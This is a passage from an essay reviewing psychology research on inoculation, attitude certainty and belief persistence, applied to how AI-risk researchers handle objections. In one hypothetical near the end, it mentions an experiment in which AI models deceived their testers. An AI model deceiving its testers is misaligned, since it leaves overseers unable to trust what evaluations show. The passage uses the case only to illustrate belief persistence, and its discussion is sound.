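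Lumsdaine and Irving Janis then tested what happens when the audience later hears the other side. In their 1953 study, high-school students heard a one-sided or a two-sided programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. A week later, some of them heard a second programme that argued the opposite. Among students who heard only the first programme, the two versions were about equally persuasive. Among those who heard both, students who had started with the two-sided version mostly kept the opinion it had given them, while those who had started with the one-sided version mostly lost it.

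### Objections with and without answers

Some two-sided messages refute the objections they mention, while others leave them unanswered. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared the two kinds in a 1999 meta-analysis, which he summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, messages that refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them, a difference equivalent to a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them (−0.05). The 1999 analysis found this disadvantage only outside advertising.

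Sally Jackson and Mike Allen had reported the same ranking in a 1987 meta-analysis. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) reproduced it in an experiment with 17 different messages, and Allen reported it again in 1991.

The differences are small, however. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) illustrates their size with an imaginary measure of persuasiveness scaled like IQ, on which a correlation of 0.10 amounts to 3 points. Compared with a message that ignores objections, one that refutes them scores about 2.4 points higher, and one that mentions them without refuting them scores about 1.5 points lower.

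These effects are also unreliable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled all 107 studies, the average correlation was −0.002, roughly what one would expect if the two kinds of message cancelled each other out. But they also estimated that a new, similar study would probably find a correlation between −0.277 and 0.273. The two kinds differ by only 0.13 on average, so separating them would leave most of that spread unexplained. An author who adds refuted objections to an essay can therefore expect a small gain at best, and the essay may persuade fewer people.

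O'Keefe concluded from his figures that people who argue for a claim can fulfil their duty to defend it against objections, apparently without becoming less persuasive. But the same figures give authors a reason to favor objections they can refute, which are the least likely to show that they are wrong. Refuting an objection probably gains an author a little support, while admitting to one she cannot answer probably loses her a little. These effects are so small, though, that they probably explain little of how research communities choose which objections to discuss.

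### McGuire's experiment

Lumsdaine and Janis had not shown what protected the students who heard the two-sided programme. It might have been hearing objections answered, or hearing objections and supporting reasons together. The psychologist William McGuire tested answers to objections and supporting reasons separately in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), published in the journal *Sociometry*.

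McGuire started from the idea that people protect their beliefs largely by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a belief challenged is confident in it but vulnerable, like a person raised in a germ-free environment. A weakened objection should stimulate that person's defences, as a vaccine does, which is why psychologists call the technique inoculation. McGuire needed sheltered beliefs, so he chose four health claims that students accepted almost without question: everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to detect tuberculosis early, penicillin had almost always been of great benefit, people should brush their teeth after every meal if possible, and everyone should see a doctor at least once a year.

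The 168 students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They had five minutes to read each message of about 600 words and underline the crucial clause in each paragraph. A supporting message gave two reasons for a belief. A refuting message mentioned two objections and answered them in detail. For example, one refuting message about yearly check-ups answered the objections that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Another answered the objections that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

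Each attack presented two objections at full strength. McGuire had two pairs of objections to each belief, so an attack could use either the pair that a student saw refuted or the other pair. The defence came before the attack in some conditions and after it in others. Each student received a different combination of messages on each of the four beliefs, then rated all four on scales from 1 to 15. The table gives the average ratings.

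| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with other objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, before the attack | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation, before the attack | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refutation, after the attack | – | 12.31 | 9.62 |
| Both, before the attack | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |
| Both, after the attack | – | 12.19 | 11.66 |

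When students had read no defence of a belief, an attack on it lowered their belief scores by 2.5 points. Scores barely fell among students who had already read a refutation of the same objections. If the attack used objections that the refutation had not covered, scores ended at 9.96, about as low as among students who had read no defence.

Protection against new objections would be a clearer sign of entrenchment, because the refutation did not address them. In this experiment, a refutation alone gave no such protection.

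The results for defences that followed the attack are more relevant to published debates, where the reply usually comes after the critique. A refutation brought belief back to 12.31 if it answered the objections in the attack, but belief stayed at 9.62 if it answered different ones. This is evidence against the idea that any reply will reassure people. However, each student read the reply within minutes of the attack, and someone who reads a reply months later may not remember exactly what the critic said.

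A student's belief immediately after reading a defence poorly predicted how well that belief would survive a later attack. Supporting reasons raised belief the most, to 13.48, but gave little protection. Belief was 11.30 after a refutation without supporting reasons, lower than the 12.44 among students who had read nothing, although the difference was not statistically reliable. A survey of credences after a rebuttal could therefore fail to detect increased resistance.

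### Protection against new objections

McGuire was surprised that refutations failed to protect against new objections, because two earlier experiments had found substantial protection. In those experiments, the attack came two days or a week after the refutation, while in this one it came immediately. He suggested that a refutation makes people realise that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to look for reasons to hold it. People who have never had to defend a belief need time to find such reasons. He expected the protection to grow at first and then shrink as the motivation wore off.

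The results for students who read both kinds of defence fit this explanation. The supporting message gave them two reasons, so they did not have to search for any, and their belief averaged 11.25 or 11.66 after an attack with new objections. Supporting reasons alone had done little, perhaps because students saw no need for them until they learned that people disputed the belief.

In their 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation research, however, John Banas and Stephen Rains found no reliable difference between protection against refuted objections and protection against new ones. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues point out in *Sixty Years Later* (2023) that the meta-analysis included none of McGuire's own experiments because his reports gave too few statistics.

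The delay before the attack may explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it, since Banas and Rains also found that people resisted about equally well whether the attack came immediately or some days later. Their comparison of delays did not examine new objections separately, though, so McGuire's explanation could still be right about those.

The choice of beliefs may matter more. Fransen and colleagues note that many later experiments used contested topics. People who have argued about a topic before know reasons for their view, so a refutation only has to remind them of those reasons. McGuire's students, by contrast, had probably never needed a reason for brushing their teeth. The meta-analysis also combined experiments with different messages and audiences, and failing to find a reliable difference between two kinds of protection does not show that they are equally effective.

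Researchers who have defended a view for years are more like the participants in the later experiments, at least in this respect, so refuting some objections probably makes them more resistant to others. Some of that resistance may be justified. If rebutting an objection leads a researcher to find further evidence, she should be harder to persuade afterwards. But if she merely recalls reasons she had already taken into account, a new objection should still lower her credence, as it should have for the Freedonians who repeated the same three reasons to every critic. Measuring resistance does not show whether a researcher found new evidence or only recalled old reasons.

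### The replication

Fransen and colleagues repeated a different experiment from 1961, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis. The original compared how well beliefs withstood an attack a few days after people had read refutations, supporting reasons or no defence. Fransen's team registered their plan in advance and used two beliefs, one from the original experiment about the benefits of antibiotics and a new one about the importance of investing in education. Students read essays of 700 to 800 words, rated the beliefs, and read an attack two to seven days later.

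Of the 1,331 students who started, 679 remained in the analysis. The researchers removed 207 who had taken part more than once and 92 who did not finish the first session or leave an email address. Another 188 rated one or both beliefs below 10 out of 15, too low for the belief to count as a truism. A further 148 never returned for the second session, and 17 returned outside the permitted period.

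The attack lowered belief by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons, and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing. The advantage of refutations, measured as Cohen's f, was 0.26 over supporting reasons and 0.21 over no defence. For two groups of equal size, Cohen's f is half the difference in standard deviations, so these advantages are roughly half and two-fifths of a standard deviation. Banas and Rains had found f values of 0.11 and 0.21 for the same comparisons.

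These effects are larger than the ones O'Keefe found for persuasion, but part of the advantage comes from where each group started. In the first session, directly after the reading, belief averaged 12.91 among students who had read refutations and 13.38 among those who had read supporting reasons. After the attack in the second session, the averages were 11.51 and 10.97. Belief therefore fell by a full point less in the refutation group, but the final gap was only about half a point. A group that has already taken some account of an objection has less far to fall when it hears the objection again, which would be a reasonable response rather than a sign of resistance.

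The exclusions could also have biased the results. The researchers first measured belief after the students had read the defences, so any students who became doubtful after reading a refuting essay could have been excluded before the attack, making the remaining students look more resistant. The three groups ended up with 233, 234 and 212 students, which gives no sign of a large imbalance, but the kinds of students excluded may still have differed between groups. Fransen and colleagues recommend that future experiments also measure belief before the defence.

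The results also differed between the two beliefs. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points after refutations and by 3.04 with no defence. On antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, too close to show any benefit. The researchers suggest that the antibiotics essays, which were more than 60 years old, may have been less credible to modern students. The replication provides good evidence that refutations can protect a widely held belief for a few days. It provides little evidence about new objections, because the attack in the experiment it repeated used objections students had already seen refuted.

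### Protection for true and false beliefs

After his experiment, McGuire told the students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", without necessarily following the evidence or expert opinion. One message of purported facts had led students to lose faith in a belief, and another had led them to keep or regain it.

Doctors later turned away from one of the beliefs McGuire protected, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray. In 1974 the World Health Organization's expert committee on tuberculosis recommended abandoning indiscriminate mass chest X-rays as a way to find cases, though health services still use X-rays to screen people at high risk. McGuire reported averages across all four beliefs, so his results do not show how well the method protected the X-ray belief in particular. But the method did not require a belief to be correct, because the student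 only had to read an objection and a plausible answer.

The other beliefs have also become less secure. When Fransen and colleagues asked 56 students about the truisms from the original experiment, average ratings ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 out of 15, and none reached the 13 that the researchers required for a truism. These ratings show how much the security of a belief can depend on whether people happen to have heard it questioned, but they don't show which claims are false, since students in either decade can be wrong.

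If refutations can protect true and false beliefs equally well, then a group's resistance to an attack is almost no evidence of whether its belief is true (the likelihood ratio is near 1). The ratio may be higher in real disputes. McGuire could make up whatever answer he needed, but researchers have to defend a view to people who can check their facts, and a true view should usually be easier to defend that way. This advantage shrinks when an answer rests on forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

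### Discernment or suspicion

Researchers now mostly use inoculation against misinformation. In games and short videos, people learn to recognise manipulative techniques, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. They then rate real and false headlines. Early reports often emphasised that participants became less likely to believe the false headlines, but growing more doubtful of all headlines would produce the same result.

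Suppose someone believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before watching a video, and 55% and 25% afterwards. She now rejects more false headlines, but she also rejects more true ones and is hardly any better at telling them apart. If she had gone to 76% and 33% instead, she would have become more discerning without becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately, as discrimination (how well a person separates true items from false ones) and response bias (the person's general tendency to answer "true" or "false").

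In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this kind of analysis to earlier studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games had mostly made players more likely to call any headline false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made participants better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them generally more sceptical or more credulous.

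Two of the 2026 reanalysis's five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have helped develop interventions of this kind, so independent analyses would be useful. But the reanalysis covers far more data than the critics' analysis and tests their explanation that the benefit comes from general suspicion. Its results make that explanation unlikely for the average benefit, though some interventions or audiences may be exceptions.

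The finding does not show whether reading rebuttals makes a research community more discerning. Fransen and colleagues distinguish training people to spot manipulation from strengthening a belief they already hold, and published rebuttals mostly do the second. In McGuire's experiment, every attack argued against the student's belief, and he did not measure whether students could tell a good objection from a bad one, so their greater resistance could have come from either discernment or suspicion.

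Researchers could distinguish discernment from suspicion by giving people unfamiliar objections, some sound and some flawed. If reading rebuttals had made people more discerning, they would reject more of the flawed objections and accept more of the sound ones, whereas if it had made them suspicious, they would reject more of both. The harder part would be finding objections to a contested view that both sides agree are sound or flawed. Planting known errors in the arguments would partly avoid this problem.

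### From students to experts

McGuire doubted that his results would hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view are already motivated to look for reasons to hold it, so he expected supporting reasons to protect them better than they had protected his students. He also thought such people might avoid refutations, which remind them how strong the objections are. Researchers who publish steelmen and invite criticism, or offer prizes for it, do not avoid all objections, but they may still prefer the ones they know how to answer.

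Experts who argue about AI risk have long known that others disagree with them, so a single rebuttal is unlikely to shock them. They can also return to a text, look up its sources and ask its author questions. McGuire's students, by contrast, had five minutes for each message and could not turn back. He warned against extending his findings to people who choose what to read, or who hear an objection from friends or from an authority in the room, which is how many objections reach researchers.

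Expert readers should also be harder to reassure with a poor answer. O'Keefe describes many experiments in which people who thought harder about a message responded more to the quality of its arguments. People think harder when a topic matters to them personally and when they know more about it, and both are true of researchers reading about their own field. In the 13 studies of argument strength that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, with an average correlation of 0.19. This effect is modest, but more than twice the advantage of refuting objections over ignoring them.

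Those experiments are less reassuring than they seem, because psychologists have often chosen their "strong" arguments by asking people which ones they found convincing. People who are swayed more by arguments chosen this way may not be better at recognizing true ones. Thinking harder also helps an expert less in judging a rebuttal that depends on a forecast than in judging one that misreports an experiment.

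Newcomers are probably closer to McGuire's students. One may first hear of AI risk from a reading list that argues that the risk is real and answers the common objections, while another may join a company where colleagues treat the danger as science fiction and have a ready reply to each warning. Within either group the main view can be close to a truism, even if it is highly controversial outside. A newcomer who later meets an objection from the list already has an answer. This saves time if the answer is good, but the newcomer may be unable to tell whether it is, and the people best able to explain its flaws may belong to the other camp.

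The strength of this effect in real research communities is uncertain. The delays in McGuire's early experiments and in the replication lasted at most a week, but newcomers to a field may read rebuttals for years. Repetition could strengthen their resistance or expose them to enough good criticism to undo it. Neither McGuire's *Sociometry* experiment nor the replication measured whether students who resisted an attack also became more certain of their belief, which would affect how they treated the next critic.

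## Experiments on growing more certain by resisting or rehearsing objections

McGuire did not measure how certain people were of their views, but the psychologists Tormala and Petty later did. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* describes experiments they published in 2002 on whether people who resist an attack on their view become more certain of it, even when the view itself does not change.

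### One message with two labels

The participants were undergraduates, and the message argued that their university should require students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. It gave four arguments: grades would improve, graduates would earn higher starting salaries, the university would be joining a national trend, and students could compare their scores with those of students elsewhere. The researchers said they were gathering reactions for the university and asked the students to list any counterarguments they could raise.

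The researchers told some students beforehand that these were the strongest arguments the university could muster. They told others that the arguments were weak and that they wanted reactions to all kinds of points. Both groups read the same text. A control group heard about the proposal but read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments. All the students then rated the proposal and said how certain they were of their attitude. In a second experiment, students also said how they would vote on the exams. The table gives the averages.

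| | Control | Message labelled weak | Message labelled strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, first experiment | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Certainty, first experiment | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Attitude, second experiment | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Certainty, second experiment | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Correlation of attitude with intended vote, second experiment | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Attitudes barely differed, but only the students who thought they had faced the strongest arguments became more certain than the control group. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation in the first experiment and nearly two-fifths in the second. The control group is an imperfect baseline because those students neither read the message nor argued with it. Comparing the two labels avoids this problem. Students wrote about as many counterarguments, of about the same quality, under both labels, so they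 do not seem to have argued harder against the "strong" message.

In another experiment, students read a second message about 15 minutes later that supported the exams with new arguments. Those who had resisted the "strong" message hardly changed their attitudes, while the others became significantly more favourable to the exams. Labelling the first message "strong" was enough to protect students who had resisted it against the new arguments, whereas in McGuire's experiment a refutation alone gave no immediate protection against new objections.

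Greater certainty can also make people easier to persuade. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reported three experiments in which raising certainty made people more resistant to persuasion if their attitude was all positive or all negative, but less resistant if they had mixed feelings. A researcher who becomes surer that the evidence on AI risk points both ways may therefore become easier to persuade.

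The students also had to notice that they had resisted, as certainty did not rise among those the researchers led to believe they had not. Tormala and Petty think people treat their own resistance as evidence. When people's view survives a strong attack, they infer that it is probably correct, because a mistaken view should have given way. Surviving a weak attack is less convincing, because even a mistaken view might have done so.

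In follow-up experiments, students became more certain after arguing against a message from an expert, but not after arguing against one from a source with little expertise. This difference appeared even when nobody had asked them to counterargue. The increase in certainty appeared mainly among students who reported thinking hard about the message, and among people who generally like to think hard. The researchers did not assign people to like thinking hard, so some other trait of such people could explain that last result.

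Certainty can also fall. In a 2003 experiment, students listed counterarguments to the exam message, and a computer program then told them, at random, that these were strong or weak compared with other students'. Attitudes didn't change on average, but students who heard that their counterarguments were weak became less certain, while the others stayed at about 7 out of 9. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports a related result from two studies with 276 and 495 participants. People who argued for their own opinion, but had little confidence in how they had argued, tended to end up with less extreme views. These findings count against the idea that defending a view always reassures its holders. But the students in the 2003 experiment were reacting to fake feedback, which had nothing to do with how good their counterarguments were.

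### The label "strongest counterargument"

An essay that presents "the strongest counterargument" to a community's view and then answers it can meet all of these conditions, whether the objection is good or bad. The title leads readers to believe that the attack is strong. A reader whose opinion is unchanged at the end can see that she has resisted it. If the essay credits the objection to a leading sceptic, the objection seems to come from an expert. People who read long technical essays also often think carefully about them.

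*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) tested such labels again. In the first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against the tests, which the researchers introduced as either the strongest or the weakest reasons. Students found the arguments more persuasive with the strong label, rating them 5.05 out of 9, compared with 4.45 with the weak label. The students wrote down their thoughts, and regardless of what they had written, a computer then told them either that they had refuted the message very well or that they had strongly supported their own opinion.

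Among students who believed they had refuted the message, certainty averaged 7.0 out of 9 with the strong label and 6.1 with the weak one. In the second experiment, 287 students read a proposal that students should work for their university, and the gap was smaller, 6.9 against 6.4. The paper gives an effect of 0.53 standard deviations for both experiments, but its averages for the second imply about 0.34. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so we cannot tell whether the strong label raised certainty or the weak label lowered it.

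Students who believed they had supported their own opinion were about equally certain under both labels. Like the Freedonians, they seem to have judged their view by the reasons they already had. Someone who answers critics by restating her own case may therefore feel as sure after a serious attack as after a trivial one.

The more a reader can trust the label "strongest", the more confidence she should gain from a successful reply to an objection that carries it. In the earlier examples, a successful answer should raise a group's credence from 70% to 87.5% if the objection is hard, but only to 71% if it is easy. If objections labelled "strongest" are hard only half the time, and the group cannot tell which ones, a successful answer should raise its credence to 78%. If they are hard one time in five, it should rise to only 74%. In practice, worried researchers usually decide which optimistic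 arguments to call the strongest, and optimists do the same with arguments for worry. The label would be more trustworthy if each camp picked out the strongest arguments for its own view.

The students in these experiments wrote their own counterarguments, whereas most members of a research community read a reply that someone else wrote. Reading a reply may increase a person's certainty less than writing one would, or more if the reply is better than any she could have written. She may also have less room to become more certain if she has held her view for years.

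In *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida studied people nearer to that position. They surveyed 295 American students three times around the 2012 presidential election. At the start of the second survey, each student read an attack on either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, based on real political advertising. Among students who read an attack on their own candidate, those who knew and cared little about politics became less certain of their choice. The politically engaged wrote more counterarguments and stayed certain, but did not clearly become more so. The researchers had expected no increase, because engaged voters already held strong opinions.

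This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence. Vitriol and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, and the 95% interval for their main result included zero. If the pattern is real, though, a survey of committed researchers might find no rise in certainty after a critique, even if arguing against it had kept their certainty from falling.

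### Seeming to have considered both sides

Readers can become more certain even when a text contains no serious objection. Derek Rucker, Petty and Pablo Briñol ran five experiments, published in 2008, in which people read about products such as a bike, a toothpaste or a pain reliever. According to Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009), the researchers kept the information the same but sometimes framed it to show that the source had considered both good and bad points. This framing made people more certain of their opinions, and in one experiment more willing to buy, though it did not make them like the products more.

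Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, attribute the result to how complete the information seemed. In the mountain bike version, for example, the message only suggested that its source had considered positive and negative reactions. People who read it thought they had a fuller picture, which accounted for their greater certainty. If a source has looked for drawbacks and mentions few or none, readers assume that few remain to be found.

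That assumption is reasonable if the source really looked. But readers may not be able to tell whether an author wrote an "Objections" section after ten minutes' thought or after years of arguing with critics. A more specific text could make readers less certain instead. The same review describes an experiment in which people who had been thinking about particular features of a bicycle became less certain of their opinion when the description left one of those features out. An essay on AI risk could similarly name the objections it does not answer, so that readers know what is missing. That should limit any certainty they gain merely from seeing both sides.

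The researchers who developed the theory ran the five experiments, which concerned products that people had only just read about. Framing probably has less effect on someone who has followed a dispute for years and knows which objections an essay has left out.

### Trying to resist and failing

Trying and failing to refute a message can leave people more certain that it is right, so arguing against opponents does not always harden people's original views. Rucker and Petty found this in experiments published in 2004. Some participants tried to find fault with a very persuasive message, failed, and changed their minds. Others thought about it more objectively and changed their minds by the same amount. Tormala and Petty report that the people who had tried to resist were more certain of their new attitude.

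The explanation is the same as for successful resistance. Someone who has looked hard for flaws and found none can infer that there are few, while someone who only considered the message's good points cannot. Becoming more certain therefore does not always strengthen a person's original view. A sceptic who tries and fails to refute the case for AI risk may become a confident supporter of it, and a worried researcher who fails to refute an optimist may become a confident optimist in the same way.

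This is evidence against a simple account of entrenchment, but it does not rule entrenchment out. Rucker and Petty's message had to be extremely compelling, and most published critiques probably are not. Someone who has been persuaded may also be harder to persuade the next time, and if she judged the message poorly, her new opinion is overconfident too.

Good arguments can change people's answers when there is a correct one to find. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave individuals arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer. People can often see that an argument about such a problem works once someone has explained it, but they cannot check a forecast about future AI systems this way.

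### Running out of objections

People who want to guard against overconfidence often try to list reasons why they might be wrong. This can fail because people judge a claim partly by how easily thoughts about it come to mind. Schwarz (2007), reviewing this research, notes that thinking of many reasons for an event often does not make people consider it more likely. Finding many reasons is difficult, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that few good reasons exist.

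In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was more predictable than it was. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed ten found the task hard, and their hindsight bias increased in both studies. Those who listed two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias.

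The group found the same effect in later studies. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, participants who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about other possible outcomes also rated the actual outcome as more likely. This suggests that the feeling of strain matters as well as the content of the thoughts.

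All of these studies concerned past events with known outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about contested views. But the same effect could occur at a workshop where people worried about AI each try to list ten reasons the danger may be small. Someone who struggles after the third might conclude that optimists have few arguments, when she just hasn't read much of their work. An optimist trying to list ten routes to catastrophe could make the same mistake.

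These findings are not a reason to stop considering alternatives. Asking for two thoughts caused no such problem in the 2002 studies, and Rucker, Tormala and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who explained several possible outcomes became less confident than people who explained only one. The workshop could ask for two objections, or remind people that running out of objections may reflect their own ignorance. It could also ask the other camp to supply the rest.

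### Assigned and sincere opponents

Groups that lack a critic sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as a person who sincerely disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, each participant sat behind a partition and discussed a personal injury case by computer with three other people, whose messages were preprogrammed. All the participants favoured low compensation, and in some groups one of the three other people argued for a high award. Participants believed either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but they read the same arguments. Afterwards, those who faced sincere dissent wrote down thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate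 wrote more thoughts supporting their own position.

Participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of advocate in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001): one whose opinion nobody knew, one known to reject the position she argued, and one known to hold it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. The dissenter typed the same prepared comments in every condition. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. Even the advocate who believed what she argued made no significant difference.

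Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they cannot persuade him to change a position he has only been assigned. A steelman is similar if readers know its author rejects it. A community may think harder about an essay by a real sceptic than about a member's steelman, even if the two make the same points. Students in the study by Gamba and colleagues moved towards the side they had to defend, so writing a steelman may open its author's mind more than its readers' minds.

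However, Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, not whether a group's conclusion was correct. She argues that dissent stimulates people even when the dissenter is wrong, so it helps a group find ideas but not decide which idea is true.

Assigned critics may also be more useful in groups whose members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups of three to divide money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Groups often persist with a losing choice in such tasks, but they did so less when their members had initially disagreed and they also appointed a devil's advocate. Appointing one may therefore be more likely to help a safety team that already includes both worried and optimistic researchers than one in which everyone agrees.

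### Judging one's own arguments

People may also be lenient towards the arguments they use to defend their views. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had participants solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then judge arguments supposedly given by other people for different answers. In one trial, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own argument as someone else's and made it look as though the participant had given a different answer. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, so they were not simply dismissing everything.

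When people knew that the arguments were their own, they rejected fewer than one in ten, according to Donders Wonders' *Agree with yourself*. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. About half the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. The excluded people tended to have done better on the reasoning problems, so the rest may have been less attentive or cared less about their original answers. Experts defending arguments they have worked on for years would probably recognise them at once.

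The trick made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. The disagreement may matter more. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and judged them about the same. They expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how good they think it is once they have tried. If they are right, taking the author's name off a rebuttal will improve a community's judgement less than giving the rebuttal to people who reject its conclusion.

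### Whether the extra certainty is deserved

The people in these experiments arguably responded reasonably. Tormala and Petty's students became more certain only by resisting arguments they believed were strong, which is rational according to probability theory. Their resistance to the second message can also be justified, because if the university had already used its strongest arguments, any new ones were probably weaker. The students had false information about the message, but they got it from psychologists they had no reason to distrust.

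This defence shows that the students' reasoning had the right form, but not that they gained the right amount of certainty. The researchers asked them to list counterarguments, but nobody checked whether these were any good before the students reported their certainty. Because the exams would have made it harder for them to graduate, most students would probably have felt they had resisted the message whether or not the exams were a good idea. Their success is therefore poor evidence against the exams, even if the arguments were the university's best.

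Careful thought should help people notice bad arguments, including their own, but people can misjudge how carefully they have thought. A review by Rucker, Tormala and colleagues describes a study in which mentally tired consumers believed they had read a toothpaste advertisement more thoroughly than other consumers did, which made them more certain of their opinions. The review also cites research in which people grew more confident as they received more information, even when it did not make them more accurate.

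The review also cautions that "overconfidence" has no clear meaning when an attitude is only a like or dislike, as the students' opinions of the exams partly were. But a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe can be too high or too low, and so can her certainty in that estimate.

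## Experiments on belief persistence and the backfire effect

When someone learns that all the evidence for a belief was invented, the belief should go back to where it started, so it is easier to say how much it should change in this case. Psychologists call it belief persistence when the belief doesn't go all the way back.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested belief persistence with 70 Stanford students. Sixty read booklets about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each man's answers to questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in half the booklets and cautious ones in the other half. The students then wrote a page explaining the link they had found. Some wrote that a good firefighter braves danger to save people, and others that a good firefighter knows when not to rush in. Two-thirds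 of the 60 students then learned that the link was fictitious, that other students had read cases showing the opposite, and that the researchers did not know the true relationship.

All the students then estimated how often good and poor firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. Among students who had not learned of the deception, those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 42 percentage points more often than poor ones. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter expected good firefighters to choose it 11 points less often. Among students who knew that the link was fictitious, the differences were 32 points more and almost 6 points less, so about 70% of the gap between the two groups' expectations remained.

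In a second experiment with 60 students, the researchers chose at random who would write an explanation. The gap was 81 points among students who wrote no explanation and never learned of the deception, 68 among those who wrote one and then learned of it, and 36 among those who learned of it without having written one. Because everyone who wrote an explanation later learned of the deception, we cannot tell whether writing one strengthened the belief at the start or made it harder to give up afterwards.

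The students had understood what the researchers told them and could describe it accurately in interviews afterwards, but they thought the relationship they had explained was the true one. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping some of the belief could be reasonable, because a fictitious case might lead someone to notice a real cause or remember a real firefighter who fits the pattern. But the researchers assigned the two patterns at random, and students explained either one easily. If people can explain a relationship about as well when it is false as when it is true, having an explanation is almost no evidence for the relationship (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

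### Writing reasons for a claim

Later experiments on misinformation found the same pattern. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations. But the misinformation had an effect between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations even after the correction. This remaining effect was larger, and corrections worked less well, when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation.

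More detailed corrections tended to work better, but belief in the false claims also tended to persist more when corrections were more detailed, which surprised the researchers. This is a correlation across studies, and it may have arisen because experimenters wrote longer corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge.

Researchers who defend a view at length spend much of their time coming up with reasons for it. Suppose a worried researcher reads about an experiment in which AI models deceived their testers, and writes a long essay on why training produces deception. A year later, someone finds a bug that explains the whole result. Her essay may barely mention the experiment, so she can reread it and find nothing to correct. An optimist who explained why deception fades as models improve would be in the same position if the data behind the trend turned out to be wrong. *Argument availability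 as a mediator of social theory perseverance* suggests that belief depends partly on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. After a year of writing, each researcher will probably think of their own arguments first.

Neither author has to abandon the essay. The students in the firefighter study lost all the evidence they had been given, whereas a researcher usually loses one piece among several. Her theory may also have been plausible before the experiment. If she wrote down how likely she thought the theory was before she heard the result, she can return to roughly that figure. Otherwise she has to estimate it after a year of writing in favour of one answer. It may help her to ask how convincing an essay she could have written if the experiment had found no deception.

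### Two studies of the death penalty

A 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper is the experiment most often cited to show that argument drives people's views further apart. They selected 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about the methods, critics' objections and the replies. They then rated the study and said how much their own views had changed.

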